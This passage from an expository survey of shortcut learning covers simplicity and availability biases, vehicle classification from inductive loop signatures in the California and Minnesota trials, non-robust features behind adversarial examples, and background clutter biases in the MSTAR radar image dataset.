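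A rule that relies on the gravel is a shortcut in either case. Robert Geirhos and colleagues discussed the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). D'Amour and colleagues summarise that paper as arguing that many rules may do well on data from the same source, but only some match the solution people intended.

### Why simple cues come first

If accuracy were the only influence on training, a network would rely on the gravel when it is right 95 percent of the time, and on the height when the gravel is right only 85 percent of the time. Neural networks do not always behave this way. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested them on cues of known simplicity. They measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed in a border that separates the classes as well as the cue allows. A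 cue such as length, with cars below a cut-off and trucks above it, needs one piece. If car engines had a medium pitch and truck engines had a low or high one, pitch would need two. Their cues had up to seven alternating bands, which need six pieces.

In one of Shah and colleagues' artificial data sets, any one of the 50 features was enough to separate the classes perfectly. One feature needed only a single cut, while for each of the other 49 the classes alternated across five bands of values. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which keeps the values realistic but breaks their link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy with the same number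 of examples when the simple feature was missing.

The same researchers also joined small photographs of cars to handwritten 0s and small photographs of trucks to handwritten 1s, then trained four standard networks on 50,000 of these pairs. All four networks used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicle photographs had essentially no effect on their outputs, so a truck joined to a 0 was still classified as a car. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicle photographs alone.

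The digit was also the more accurate cue, so this test alone cannot show whether the networks relied on it for its simplicity or its accuracy. In another of their experiments, the simple feature was the less accurate one. The best cut on it was right only 95 percent of the time, while each complex feature allowed 100 percent. Six small networks still scored between 94.0 and 94.9 percent on the test set, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced their accuracy to about 50 percent. A search over the learning rate and three other training settings did not change this. Without the simple feature, the networks reached 100 percent, so its presence lowered their accuracy by about five points even on data from the same source as the training data.

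The gradient from the six-vehicle example helps explain this. It is the average of (output − label) × feature, with every output starting at 0.5. If the standardised length is −1 for cars and +1 for trucks, each vehicle contributes −0.5, so the gradient is −0.5 and the weight on length starts to grow. If the pitch is 0 for cars, −1 for half of the trucks and +1 for the rest, the cars contribute nothing and the two groups of trucks cancel out, so the gradient is zero.

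A network with hidden nodes can learn two cuts on pitch, but at the start of training the gradient toward them is almost zero. Meanwhile, the network reduces its error by using length. Once the output for a truck reaches 0.95, the factor (output − label), which scales the change in every weight, is a tenth of its initial size. By the time some nodes could begin to use pitch, little error remains. Shah and colleagues prove a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and a cue with three bands. They show that training enlarges the weights on the simple cue but barely changes those on the banded cue.

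Gradient descent may not be the only cause. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes simplicity bias as a tendency that networks have even before training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions because of the operations their nodes perform, such as max(0, ·). These explanations are compatible, since a network may start close to simple functions and training may then reach them first.

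It is less clear how far the results carry over to ordinary photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. The cues in real photographs are rarely as easy to tell apart as a picture and a digit attached to it.

Work from 2026 suggests that the bias toward simple rules persists in newer designs but can be reduced. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study of transformers, the design behind most language models, in which researchers could construct noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn because they are strongly biased toward simple functions. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports that a modified training procedure overcame misleading correlations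 in simple settings, which suggests that standard training is at least partly why networks neglect complex cues.

### Cues that fill the input

A cue can also be easy to learn because it produces large differences in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core cue and a less predictive potential shortcut. Each followed a bell curve whose centre was positive for one class and negative for the other. They then spread both numbers over inputs of 100 values and multiplied the shortcut's contribution by a constant. Multiplying by 64, for example, makes the shortcut more prominent but adds no information.

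The networks trained on 3,200 examples in which the core cue was right 90 percent of the time. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically optimal rule on 900 combinations of the two cues. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less accurate than the core cue, for example when it was right 85 percent of the time and amplified 64-fold. Adding layers increased this bias, while purely linear models showed little of it.

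Changing the units moved the maximum-margin line for the six vehicles because many lines separate them perfectly, and the units helped to select one. The result for linear models is different because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, and the loss has a single best line. A linear model can keep that line after a feature is amplified 64-fold by making the feature's weight 64 times smaller.

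Hermann and colleagues also used several approximations to derive a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. According to the formula, the network's output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger aμ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's centre from zero, in standard deviations. An accuracy of 90 percent corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85 percent corresponds to 1.04, so the weaker cue needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of the stronger one to become more influential. The formula predicts which cue has more influence, but not how many errors this causes.

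In images, making a cue larger can have the same effect as amplifying it. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. When the cues were equally accurate, the network relied more on the larger shape. At an availability ratio of four, it did so even when the larger shape's cue was less accurate.

They found a similar effect in photographs of land birds and water birds. The bird indicated the correct label 99 percent of the time, but the background influenced the network more than it would influence an optimal rule. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings. The ground can likewise cover more of a picture than the vehicle does, in radar images as well as photographs. A network might therefore rely on the gravel even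 if the gravel indicated the correct label only 85 percent of the time, and score 85 percent on the test set when 90 percent was possible.

The two properties may be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut's measured availability rises as the shortcut predicts the label better. It also reports that the measure can miss a shortcut when the data contains several.

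### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine simplicity and accuracy in a single cost, measured in bits. Given a rule p and N training examples, the expected cost is

$$\text{bits to describe } p \;+\; N \times \text{average bits per label, given } p$$

An accurate rule needs fewer bits to encode each label because it makes the labels more predictable. The theory predicts that a network will behave like the rule that needs the fewest bits in total to describe the rule itself and encode the labels.

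Suppose a rule based on the gravel is right 90 percent of the time and a rule based on the vehicle's shape is right 95 percent of the time. With well-calibrated probabilities, each label takes an average of 0.469 bits to encode using the gravel and 0.286 bits using the shape. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, the combined length of the rule and the encoded labels is shorter for the gravel up to about 11,000 photographs, and shorter for the shape after that. In the earlier example, however, the gravel rule was both simpler and more accurate than the height rule, so height alone would give a longer total for any number of photographs from the same sites.

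A more varied collection of photographs could make the classifier favor height over gravel. If 20 percent of the photographs came from places where the background carries no information, gravel's overall accuracy would fall from 95 to 86 percent, and height would outweigh it whenever the two disagreed.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and the last column of pixels held a reliable one that required memorising many patterns. Both cues depended on which artificial environment the image came from. The researchers trained networks on data sets of different sizes and found the size at which the networks switched from relying on one cue to the other. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and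 the theory predicts a sudden jump.

As the data grew, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the shape of the digit. But in the experiments with the memorised patterns, reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate amount of data and then fell as the networks learned the patterns. More data from the same places can therefore stop a network from relying on a simple shortcut and later lead it to rely on a complicated one. For vehicles, a complicated shortcut might be the stains and tyre marks at each depot. These experiments use separate, artificial cues, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real cues often overlap and predict the label only partially.

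### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about the built-in preferences of image networks is that they favour texture over shape. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People mostly named the object that supplied the shape, while convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, mostly named the one that supplied the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks recognise objects by their surface texture.

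Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the pasted textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert's team weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and compared the networks with 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. A filter smoothed away texture. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes such as the outline of a wheel.

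A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy without texture and 83 percent without the overall shape, but only 28 percent without local shape. Without local shape, people kept 76 percent, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern procedure kept 62 percent, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 percent. Some other designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet variants, still depended heavily on local shape. Networks trained on both images and text came closest to the human pattern.

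Burgert and colleagues chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so the figures may not apply to harder pictures. They also find that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than networks for everyday photographs do, so the correction for everyday objects may not hold for vehicles seen from above.

The two kinds of experiment can disagree because they measure different things. In the example of the gravel and the body height, the rule would follow the background every time in a test with conflicting cues. If someone blanked out the background so that it contributed nothing, the rule would depend on the height, and accuracy would fall only from 95 to 90 percent. Blanking out the vehicle would not reduce accuracy at all. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* therefore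 uses both kinds of test on a range of networks, including transformers and models trained on images with text.

### Soldiers and thermal images

People who learn vehicles from pictures face the same ambiguity. A thermal sight shows heat, so an engine that has been running appears as a bright patch, while the rest of the vehicle can look different depending on the weather and recent use. If a soldier studies only a few thermal pictures of a tank, all taken from the left against cold ground, the engine's position and the look of the ground identify the tank equally well, but only the engine's position will still help in another place.

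O'Kane and O'Connor (1998), in *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training*, describe software meant to direct trainees towards the useful cues. In an experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, they found that it effectively taught the shapes and locations of the heat sources, mainly engines. Soldiers who learned these cues may also have learned incidental details of the training pictures, and only testing them on pictures taken under different conditions would show which they were relying on.

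## Real patterns that people do not recognise

A classifier's rule can use cues that no soldier or traffic engineer would think of and still depend on the vehicle itself. For example, a person looking at a loop signature sees a curve with a few humps, not wheels, windows or cargo. Yet classifiers trained on these curves put most vehicles in the right class, including classes that the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines by the number of axles, which a loop does not count.

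### How a truck becomes 60 numbers

As the front of the five-axle truck from the axle-table example crosses a 6-foot loop, metal covers more of the wire and the curve rises. The curve stays high while the tractor's frame and axles pass close to the road, then falls as the middle of the trailer passes, because its floor is higher. The trailer's axles bring metal close to the road again, so the curve rises once more before returning to zero.

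The two axles at the back of the tractor are closer together than the loop is long, so both are briefly above it at the same time and their effects merge. Li, Tok and Ritchie (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble Neural Network Approach for FHWA Axle-based Vehicle Classification*, therefore warn that a signature does not directly show where the axles are. They still used signatures to predict the FHWA classes, with data from more than 44,000 vehicles at 20 sites in California. Most of the vehicles were recorded in truck lanes.

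The first obstacle is that signatures differ in length. At 60 miles per hour, a sensor taking 1,000 readings a second records about 250 readings for a 16-foot car and about 800 for a 65-foot truck. The network needs the same number of inputs for every vehicle, so Li and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the readings and took 31 equally spaced heights from it. They also rescaled every curve to the same duration and the same range of heights.

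With five heights instead of 31, a curve of 0, 0.8, 2.0, 1.2 and 0 percent becomes 0, 0.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0 when each height is divided by the largest. The differences between neighbours are 0.4, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.6, which describe how steeply the curve rises and falls. Li and colleagues computed 30 such differences, rescaled them too, and dropped the last of the 31 heights, which left 60 features. The differences are calculated from the heights, so they leave the network less to compute but add no new information, although Li and colleagues call the features independent.

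This procedure discards length and peak, the two features that separated the six invented vehicles, and leaves the shape of the curve. A single loop could not have measured length anyway, because a short, slow vehicle and a long, fast one can occupy it for the same time.

Some information about length may remain in that shape. A vehicle's front edge travels 6 feet to cross the loop, and the whole vehicle travels its own length plus 6 feet to clear it. The initial rise therefore fills about 27 percent of the rescaled signature for a 16-foot car, but only about 8 percent for a 65-foot truck. A network could use the steepness of the rise as a measure of length, even without being given length as a feature. Li and colleagues did not test whether their network did this.

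### Bodies instead of axles

Their network has six hidden layers of 256 nodes each, with about 350,000 adjustable numbers in total. During training, a method called dropout switched off a random 30 percent of the nodes in each layer, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. The researchers trained ten such networks on ten resampled versions of the training set and averaged their outputs.

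The combined classifier was right for 92 percent of 10,481 test vehicles. It recognised 99 percent of the Class 9 trucks (five axles, one trailer) and 97 percent of the Class 11 trucks (two or more trailers, five or fewer axles). Its errors suggest that it inferred the class from the type of trailer, without counting axles. Class 10 trucks have at least one more axle than Class 9 trucks, but the classifier put 20 of the 29 in Class 9. One of those 20 pulled a drop-frame van, a trailer with a lowered floor, and most trailers of that kind belong to five-axle trucks. The classifier also put 63 of the 427 Class 8 trucks, which have four axles or fewer, in Class 9. At least one of these pulled an enclosed van much like those that five-axle trucks pull.

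Li and colleagues conclude that the network "likely inferred" the classes from body types, recognising the kind of truck from the shape of its underside and giving it the class that such trucks usually have. The evidence is indirect, since they examined errors and did not change a truck's body while keeping its axles the same. But the explanation fits the errors and would also explain why the rule works so well for the common combinations.

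Such a rule depends on both the vehicle and which vehicles companies choose to run. Size and weight laws differ between states, so a body that usually has five axles in California may often have six elsewhere. A change in the law could make the rule less accurate even if the bodies stayed the same. When Li and colleagues tested the classifier at a separate site, with data from another time, its accuracy was 87 percent, five points lower. A different mix of trucks, differences in the loops, or differences in how people drove over them could explain the drop.

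Many buses and two-axle trucks have the same axle spacing, so a classifier can separate them better by their bodies. Li and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to improve an axle-based classifier by fitting a bell curve to each class's spacings and moving the borders between classes accordingly. This reduced the overall error rate but led to more mistakes on buses. A bus and a truck with the same axle spacing can have quite different undersides, which helped the signature classifier recognise 78 percent of the buses in the Irvine test set.

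Body type is also valuable in itself. An axle table puts a tanker, a flatbed and an enclosed van in the same class if their axles match, although they carry different goods. The Class 9 trucks in the Irvine data had 40 body types, and Li and colleagues show that several have distinct signatures. Hernandez (2014), in *Integration of Weigh-In-Motion and Inductive Signature Data for Truck Body Classification*, built classifiers for truck and trailer bodies from weigh-in-motion measurements alone, from signatures alone and from both together. The combined version used the measured axle spacings to split the signature, so that it could treat tractor and trailer separately. Hernandez then used its output to estimate average payloads by body type. According to Li and colleagues, such methods distinguish truck bodies with relatively high accuracy.

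A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between such classifiers. Li and colleagues compare theirs with an earlier one that also scored 92 percent, but on a test set in which 78 percent of the vehicles were cars. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the classifier finds (recall) with the share of its answers for that class that are right (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

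Averaged over the classes, the Irvine classifier scored 0.83 and the earlier one 0.50. The comparison is not entirely fair, because precision depends on how rare a class is. The earlier test set contained only three Class 7 trucks (single-unit trucks with four or more axles) among 14,270 vehicles. The earlier classifier found two of them, but it also mislabelled about two dozen other vehicles as Class 7, which reduced its F1 score for that class to 0.13. The same number of mistakes would have lowered the score much less on the Irvine test set, which had 77 such trucks. The earlier classifier was better on cars, with a recall of 97 percent against 85 percent.

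### Cars and pickups in Minnesota

Most people can tell a sedan from a pickup at a glance by the pickup's open bed, but a loop senses only the underside of a vehicle. This limitation mattered when the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) tried a commercial signature system that CLR Analytics had developed in California. The system describes each curve as a combination of short waves of different widths, known as wavelets, and looks for the most similar signatures in a library of labelled ones. It is a nearest-neighbour method, with the library as its training set.

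*Investigating Inductive Loop Signature Technology for Statewide Vehicle Classification Counts* (Liao, 2018) compared the system's answers with video of 8,133 vehicles in 24 short samples from Minnesota roads. The answers matched the video for an average of 75 percent of the vehicles in a sample, ranging from 65 to 90 percent. MnDOT's *Leveraging Existing Inductive Loops to Classify Highway Vehicles* (2019) calls the results disappointing. The system recognised 81 percent of cars and put 17 percent in Class 3, with the pickups and vans. (The 2018 report gives 90 percent for cars in its abstract but 81 in its summary.) In every other class, the system's answers matched the video for fewer than half of the vehicles.

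Liao attributed the confusion to modern sedans, pickups and sport utility vehicles having similar chassis, and therefore very similar signatures. This is plausible, but the class definitions may also contribute, since Class 3 includes some sport utility vehicles and not others.

Later trials make it doubtful that the likeness between car and pickup signatures was the main problem. Liao (2021), in *Refining Inductive Loop Signature Technology for Statewide Vehicle Classification Counts*, tested an updated version of the system on 10,837 vehicles at two stations, one of which had been part of the first trial. The system classified 93 percent of vehicles correctly under the FHWA's 13 classes, and 96 percent under a seven-class scheme that merges the nine truck classes into three. It recognised 99 percent of cars and put fewer than 1 percent of them in Class 3. No software update could have achieved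 this if the signatures of cars and pickups had been too similar to separate.

Minge, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of Inductive Loop Signature Technology for Vehicle Classification Counts*, then tested the system at five sites that had not been in the earlier trials. Their tables cover 12,342 vehicles, although the text gives 11,926. Overall accuracy was 94.5 percent with 13 classes and 95.8 percent with seven, and it exceeded 91 percent at every site. The rule therefore also worked on new roads and, presumably, on mostly new vehicles. MnDOT's *An Evaluation of Vehicle Identification Technology* (2025) rounds the 13-class result to 95 percent.

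| Class | Irvine test set | Minnesota, 2021 | Minnesota, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: cars | 85% of 847 | 99% | 99% of 8,809 |
| 3: pickups and vans | 93% of 2,057 | 93% | 91% of 2,488 |
| 4: buses | 78% of 268 | too few | 27% of 66 |
| 5: two-axle trucks | 86% of 1,579 | 87% | 63% of 292 |
| 6: three-axle trucks | 75% of 362 | 52% | 70% of 73 |
| 8: one trailer, four or fewer axles | 71% of 427 | too few | 15% of 26 |
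| 9: one trailer, five axles | 99% of 4,318 | 86% | 87% of 502 |
| 10: one trailer, six or more axles | 17% of 29 | too few | 57% of 35 |

(California has a separate class for one kind of five-axle truck, so the Irvine figure for Class 9 leaves those trucks out.)

The overall figure for Minnesota mostly reflects the cars, which made up 71 percent of the vehicles in 2024. The average accuracy across the 13 classes is only about 50 percent, though several of those classes contained fewer than 30 vehicles. The system put 74 percent of the 956 trucks in the right class. Its errors were usually small, such as confusing single-trailer trucks that differ only in the number of axles. When Minge and colleagues merged Classes 8, 9 and 10, accuracy for the merged group was 97 percent.

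A person rarely mistakes a bus for a truck, but the system put 39 of the 66 buses in the classes for single-unit trucks. The Irvine result suggests that the sensor is not the limit. Li and colleagues had 772 buses in their data, and their classifier recognised most of those in the test set, so the Minnesota system might also recognise most buses if its library had more of them.

The number of training examples may also influence whether a classifier more often mistakes cars for pickups or pickups for cars. The Irvine data contained almost three times as many Class 3 vehicles as cars. As expected, the classifier erred towards the class that was more common in training, labelling 14 percent of the test cars as Class 3 but only 4 percent of the Class 3 vehicles as cars. In Minnesota in 2024, where cars were more common, the classifier there labelled 1 percent of cars as Class 3 and 6 percent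 of Class 3 vehicles as cars. The composition of the Minnesota training library is not public, so the same explanation may not hold for those errors.

Retractable axles, which drivers can raise, caused errors that are harder to correct. In 2021 the system put 37 percent of three-axle trucks in the two-axle class, and Liao found that many of these trucks had retractable axles. Raising an axle changes the truck's official class but moves the metal only a little farther from the wire. The error matters to road builders because a typical three-axle truck in Minnesota counts for about ten times as much pavement wear as a typical two-axle truck.

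CLR Analytics tried to improve accuracy by adding the signatures of 2,000 vehicles from one of the two stations to the library and making the recorded curves more detailed. When Liao tested the system again at that station six months later, accuracy had risen from 52 to 57 percent for three-axle trucks but fallen from 87 to 80 percent for two-axle trucks. Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though the test favoured the new library, which contained vehicles from the same lanes. The season may explain some of the difference between the two tests, since twice as many pickups were pulling trailers in July as in January.

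Minge and colleagues attribute some errors to vehicles that were off-centre in their lane or changing speed as they crossed the loop, both of which distort the curve. Some of the labels may also have been wrong, because the camera angle at two sites often made it hard for people to see the axles.

At one of these sites, the researchers also compared the loops with a commercial video system, whose sensor is much closer to human vision. The video system missed 23 percent of 528 vehicles and classified 86 percent of the rest correctly. The loop system detected all 528 and classified 92 percent correctly. This was a small test of one product in one place, but it does not support the idea that a rule must use what people see to be accurate.

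### Round and rectangular loops

A vehicle's signature also depends on the shape of the loop. Suppose the signal is proportional to the share of the loop that the vehicle covers. When a straight front bumper is a quarter of the way across, the vehicle covers 25 percent of a square loop but only about 20 percent of a round one, because a circle is narrow at its edge. The signal from a round loop therefore rises more slowly at first, and a classifier trained on one shape might misclassify signatures from the other.

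The first Minnesota trial came close to testing this. Its library came from California, where the original study used round loops and reported an average match of about 92 percent. The loops in Minnesota were rectangular. Liao lists loop shape among the suspected causes of the poor results, along with the Californian library, unsuitable settings and signals that leaked in from neighbouring lanes.

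One sample of 517 vehicles came from a site where Liao found many more abnormal signatures in one lane than in the other, probably because of damaged loops or faulty wiring. The system was right for 84.5 percent of the vehicles in both lanes together and for 90.8 percent of those in the better lane. Both lanes had the same loop shape and used the same library, so neither factor can explain the difference between them. The better lane also nearly matched the Californian result despite these two factors, although one short sample is weak evidence.

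The 2021 and 2024 results show that a system first developed in California can work on Minnesota's loops. But CLR Analytics had since revised the software, its thresholds and its library, and the library later included local vehicles. None of these trials tested an unchanged rule on two loop shapes in otherwise equal conditions, and none tested a rule from square loops on round ones. It is therefore still unknown how well a rule developed on one loop shape works on another.

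### Steel, sound and vibration

Other sensors also pick up usable patterns that people would struggle to recognise, though the results are mixed. Sing Yiu Cheung and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2005 that they could sort vehicles into six types with about 60 percent accuracy using a magnetic sensor. This is far better than guessing among the six types, but the test involved only 37 vehicles and one sensor. They did not use length as a feature, so the rule relied on how the steel was distributed along the vehicle.

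Sound and ground vibration depend more on how a vehicle is moving. In 2004 Marco Duarte and Yu Hen Hu published a data set recorded with microphones and ground sensors at a Marine Corps base in the Californian desert. It covers two military vehicles that are easy to tell apart by sight, a tracked amphibious carrier and a heavy wheeled truck. Duarte and Hu's classifiers were right for roughly 70 percent of the sound samples and a little over 60 percent of the vibration samples. The training and test samples came from the same site and the same two types of vehicle, so the figures don't measure how well the classifiers would work on other ground or with other vehicles.

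Vibration works better when the sensor is in the pavement and the rule uses a specific feature of the signal. Li and colleagues describe a wireless accelerometer system that locates the vibration peak as each axle passes and derives the vehicle class from the axles. It was about as accurate as a weigh-in-motion station. People would not recognise a truck in this signal either, but the system uses the familiar rule about axles. Like other axle-based rules, it cannot separate classes with overlapping axle spacings.

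### Useful patterns that are invisible to people

Engineers can at least say what in a vehicle might produce a pattern in its loop signature, but some image classifiers appear to use patterns that nobody can point to. The debate about these patterns began with adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets wrong after someone has changed them too slightly for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples often arise because networks have learned something true about the data, whereas many researchers had treated them as defects in the networks.

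They consider a feature f(x) and a label y that is either −1 or +1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary may change each input by a small amount δ in the most harmful way:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature is useful and non-robust if it predicts the class of ordinary inputs and if a change to the input too small for people to notice can reverse that prediction.

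To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cars, trucks, ships and aeroplanes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, changed the pixels slightly until a trained network chose that class, and then made it the photograph's label. A photograph that still looked like a truck might now be labelled "frog". To a person, the new labels look meaningless.

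A new network trained only on this set correctly labelled 63.3 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 95.3 percent for a network with normal training and 10 percent for guessing. The visible objects in the training set had almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny changes. What it learned helped with unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain similar patterns.

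In a second version, every class was given the label of the next one in the list, so ships were labelled "truck" and trucks "aeroplane". A network that learned to recognise the visible objects would be wrong on nearly every test photograph, but the network trained on these labels still classified 43.7 percent correctly. On a simplified version of ImageNet with larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9 percent with the first version and 64.4 percent with the second, compared with 96.6 percent with normal training.

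In one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in 2019, Gabriel Goh suspected that the small changes also strengthened some robust features, which would have helped the network in the first version. Using only robust features from that training set, he reached 23.5 percent accuracy, so they may account for part of the 63.3 percent. He found that they helped much less in the second version, so that version is the stronger evidence.

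Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a particular network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the real classes, so some adversarial examples are just defects. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their argument holds as long as some adversarial examples rest on useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not fool other networks, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often do, as we would expect if the ordinary ones exploit patterns that many networks learn.

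Eric Wallace offered a different reading of the relabelling experiment. He took training photographs that a partly trained network had misclassified, left the pixels unchanged, and used the network's wrong answers as labels. A new network trained only on these errors still classified about half of the ordinary test photographs correctly. Apparently, a network's mistakes contain enough information about its rule for another network to recover much of it. On this view, the original experiment is one case of copying a rule from a network's outputs. Wallace's result shows that networks can learn from seemingly wrong labels even without adversarial changes, but it does not refute Ilyas and colleagues, because the copied rule still has to predict the correct labels.

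Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer agreed that networks use patterns people miss, and pointed to simpler evidence. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail could classify more than half of such images correctly, although people can see almost nothing in them. Hendrycks and Gilmer argued that researchers should therefore study many kinds of disturbance, not only tiny adversarial ones.

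All these tests used held-back photographs from the same collections as the training photographs, so a pattern caused by how people selected or compressed the images would pass these tests as easily as one caused by the trucks and frogs themselves.

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher, took up the question of what such patterns are in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). He argues that some may be neither real properties of the objects nor plain mistakes, but artefacts of the network's processing. His comparison is with lens flare, the bright spots that appear when strong light scatters inside a camera. There is no such spot in the scene, and a viewer who took it for an object would be wrong. But someone who knows how flare arises can use it to work out where the sun was. In the same way, a processing artefact may be useful to those who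 understand its origin and misleading to those who do not. (The gravel at the truck depot was an artifact in another sense, because it came from the collection of the data.)

The initial rise of a rescaled loop signature is a simple example of a pattern that depends on both the object and the instrument. It fills 27 percent of the curve for a 16-foot car only because the loop is 6 feet long. On a 12-foot loop, it would fill about 16 percent of the curve for a 65-foot truck, the same share as for a truck half as long on the 6-foot loop. A classifier that had learned to judge length from the rise on the 6-foot loop would misjudge every truck on the 12-foot loop, but an engineer who knew what caused the rise could correct for the loop's size.

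## Radar images: recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Some cues that radar classifiers can use come from the ground beside the vehicle and, unlike the rise of a loop signature, have nothing to do with the vehicle's type. In two public collections of radar images, classifiers trained on images with the vehicle blanked out still classified most of them correctly.

### Target, shadow and clutter

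A radar image of a parked vehicle has three parts: the target, which is the vehicle's own bright points; the shadow behind it, where the wave cannot reach the ground; and the clutter, which is the return from the surrounding ground. The shadow falls on the ground, but its shape comes from the vehicle, so a rule that uses the shadow uses real information about the vehicle. On flat ground the shadow's length is about h / tan δ, where h is the vehicle's height and δ is the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks. At 15 degrees, a tank 2.3 metres high casts a shadow about 8.6 metres long.

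The clutter can also contain echoes from the vehicle. Some waves bounce off both the ground and the vehicle before they return. Because they travel farther than a direct echo, the radar places them farther away, on what looks like bare ground. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) point out that these multipath echoes contain information about the heights of a vehicle's parts.

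Clutter can also differ between classes for reasons unrelated to the vehicles. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, studied this in MSTAR, the best-known collection of radar images of vehicles. They used the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average pixel value of the target with that of the clutter:

$$\text{SCR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean of target}}{\text{mean of clutter}}$$

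The ratio is 12 decibels if the target's average is four times the clutter's, and 9.5 if it is three times. The ratio varied between classes, but each class had much the same ratio in the training and test images. Some of the variation must come from the vehicles, since a stronger reflector raises the ratio on any ground. The ground may also contribute. All the scenes were flat grassland, but Li and colleagues note that the height, density and moisture of vegetation affect its echoes.

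### How MSTAR was collected and split

MSTAR stands for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. Sandia National Laboratories recorded the images from the air in the 1990s, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres, for two American military research agencies. The usual version covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armoured carriers, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of target recognition in radar images still use MSTAR.

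In the standard test, researchers train a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. The two-degree difference changes the images little. For example, the shadow of the 2.3-metre-tall tank grows from 7.5 to 8.6 metres.

The split also puts the same individual vehicles in both the training and test sets. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) lists three tanks in its T-72 class, with serial numbers 132, 812 and S7. Each appears in about 230 training images and 195 test images. The ground is often the same as well. MSTAR includes three grassland sites, but Liu and colleagues report that most of the public images come from one of them.

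These conditions suggest how the ground could reveal the class. If a tank stayed in one spot while the aircraft recorded it from every side, all its images would share a patch of grass that appears in no other class. A network could then learn to recognise the patch instead of the tank and still score well on the test at 15 degrees. The collection details that might confirm this explanation are not public.

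### The clutter finding from 2004 to 2021

The first warnings came in 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and two co-authors reported that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images. They advised against drawing conclusions from those scores about real conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the later history.

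In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017), Belloni, Balleri and colleagues cited good scores on images with hidden targets as a sign that the MSTAR data set was biased. Their group at Cranfield University recorded scale models of three military vehicles in a laboratory, with different backgrounds for training and testing. A network that scored 98.2 percent on MSTAR's ten classes scored 92.5 percent on these three. The turret positions and depression angles also changed between training and testing, so the background may explain only part of the difference.

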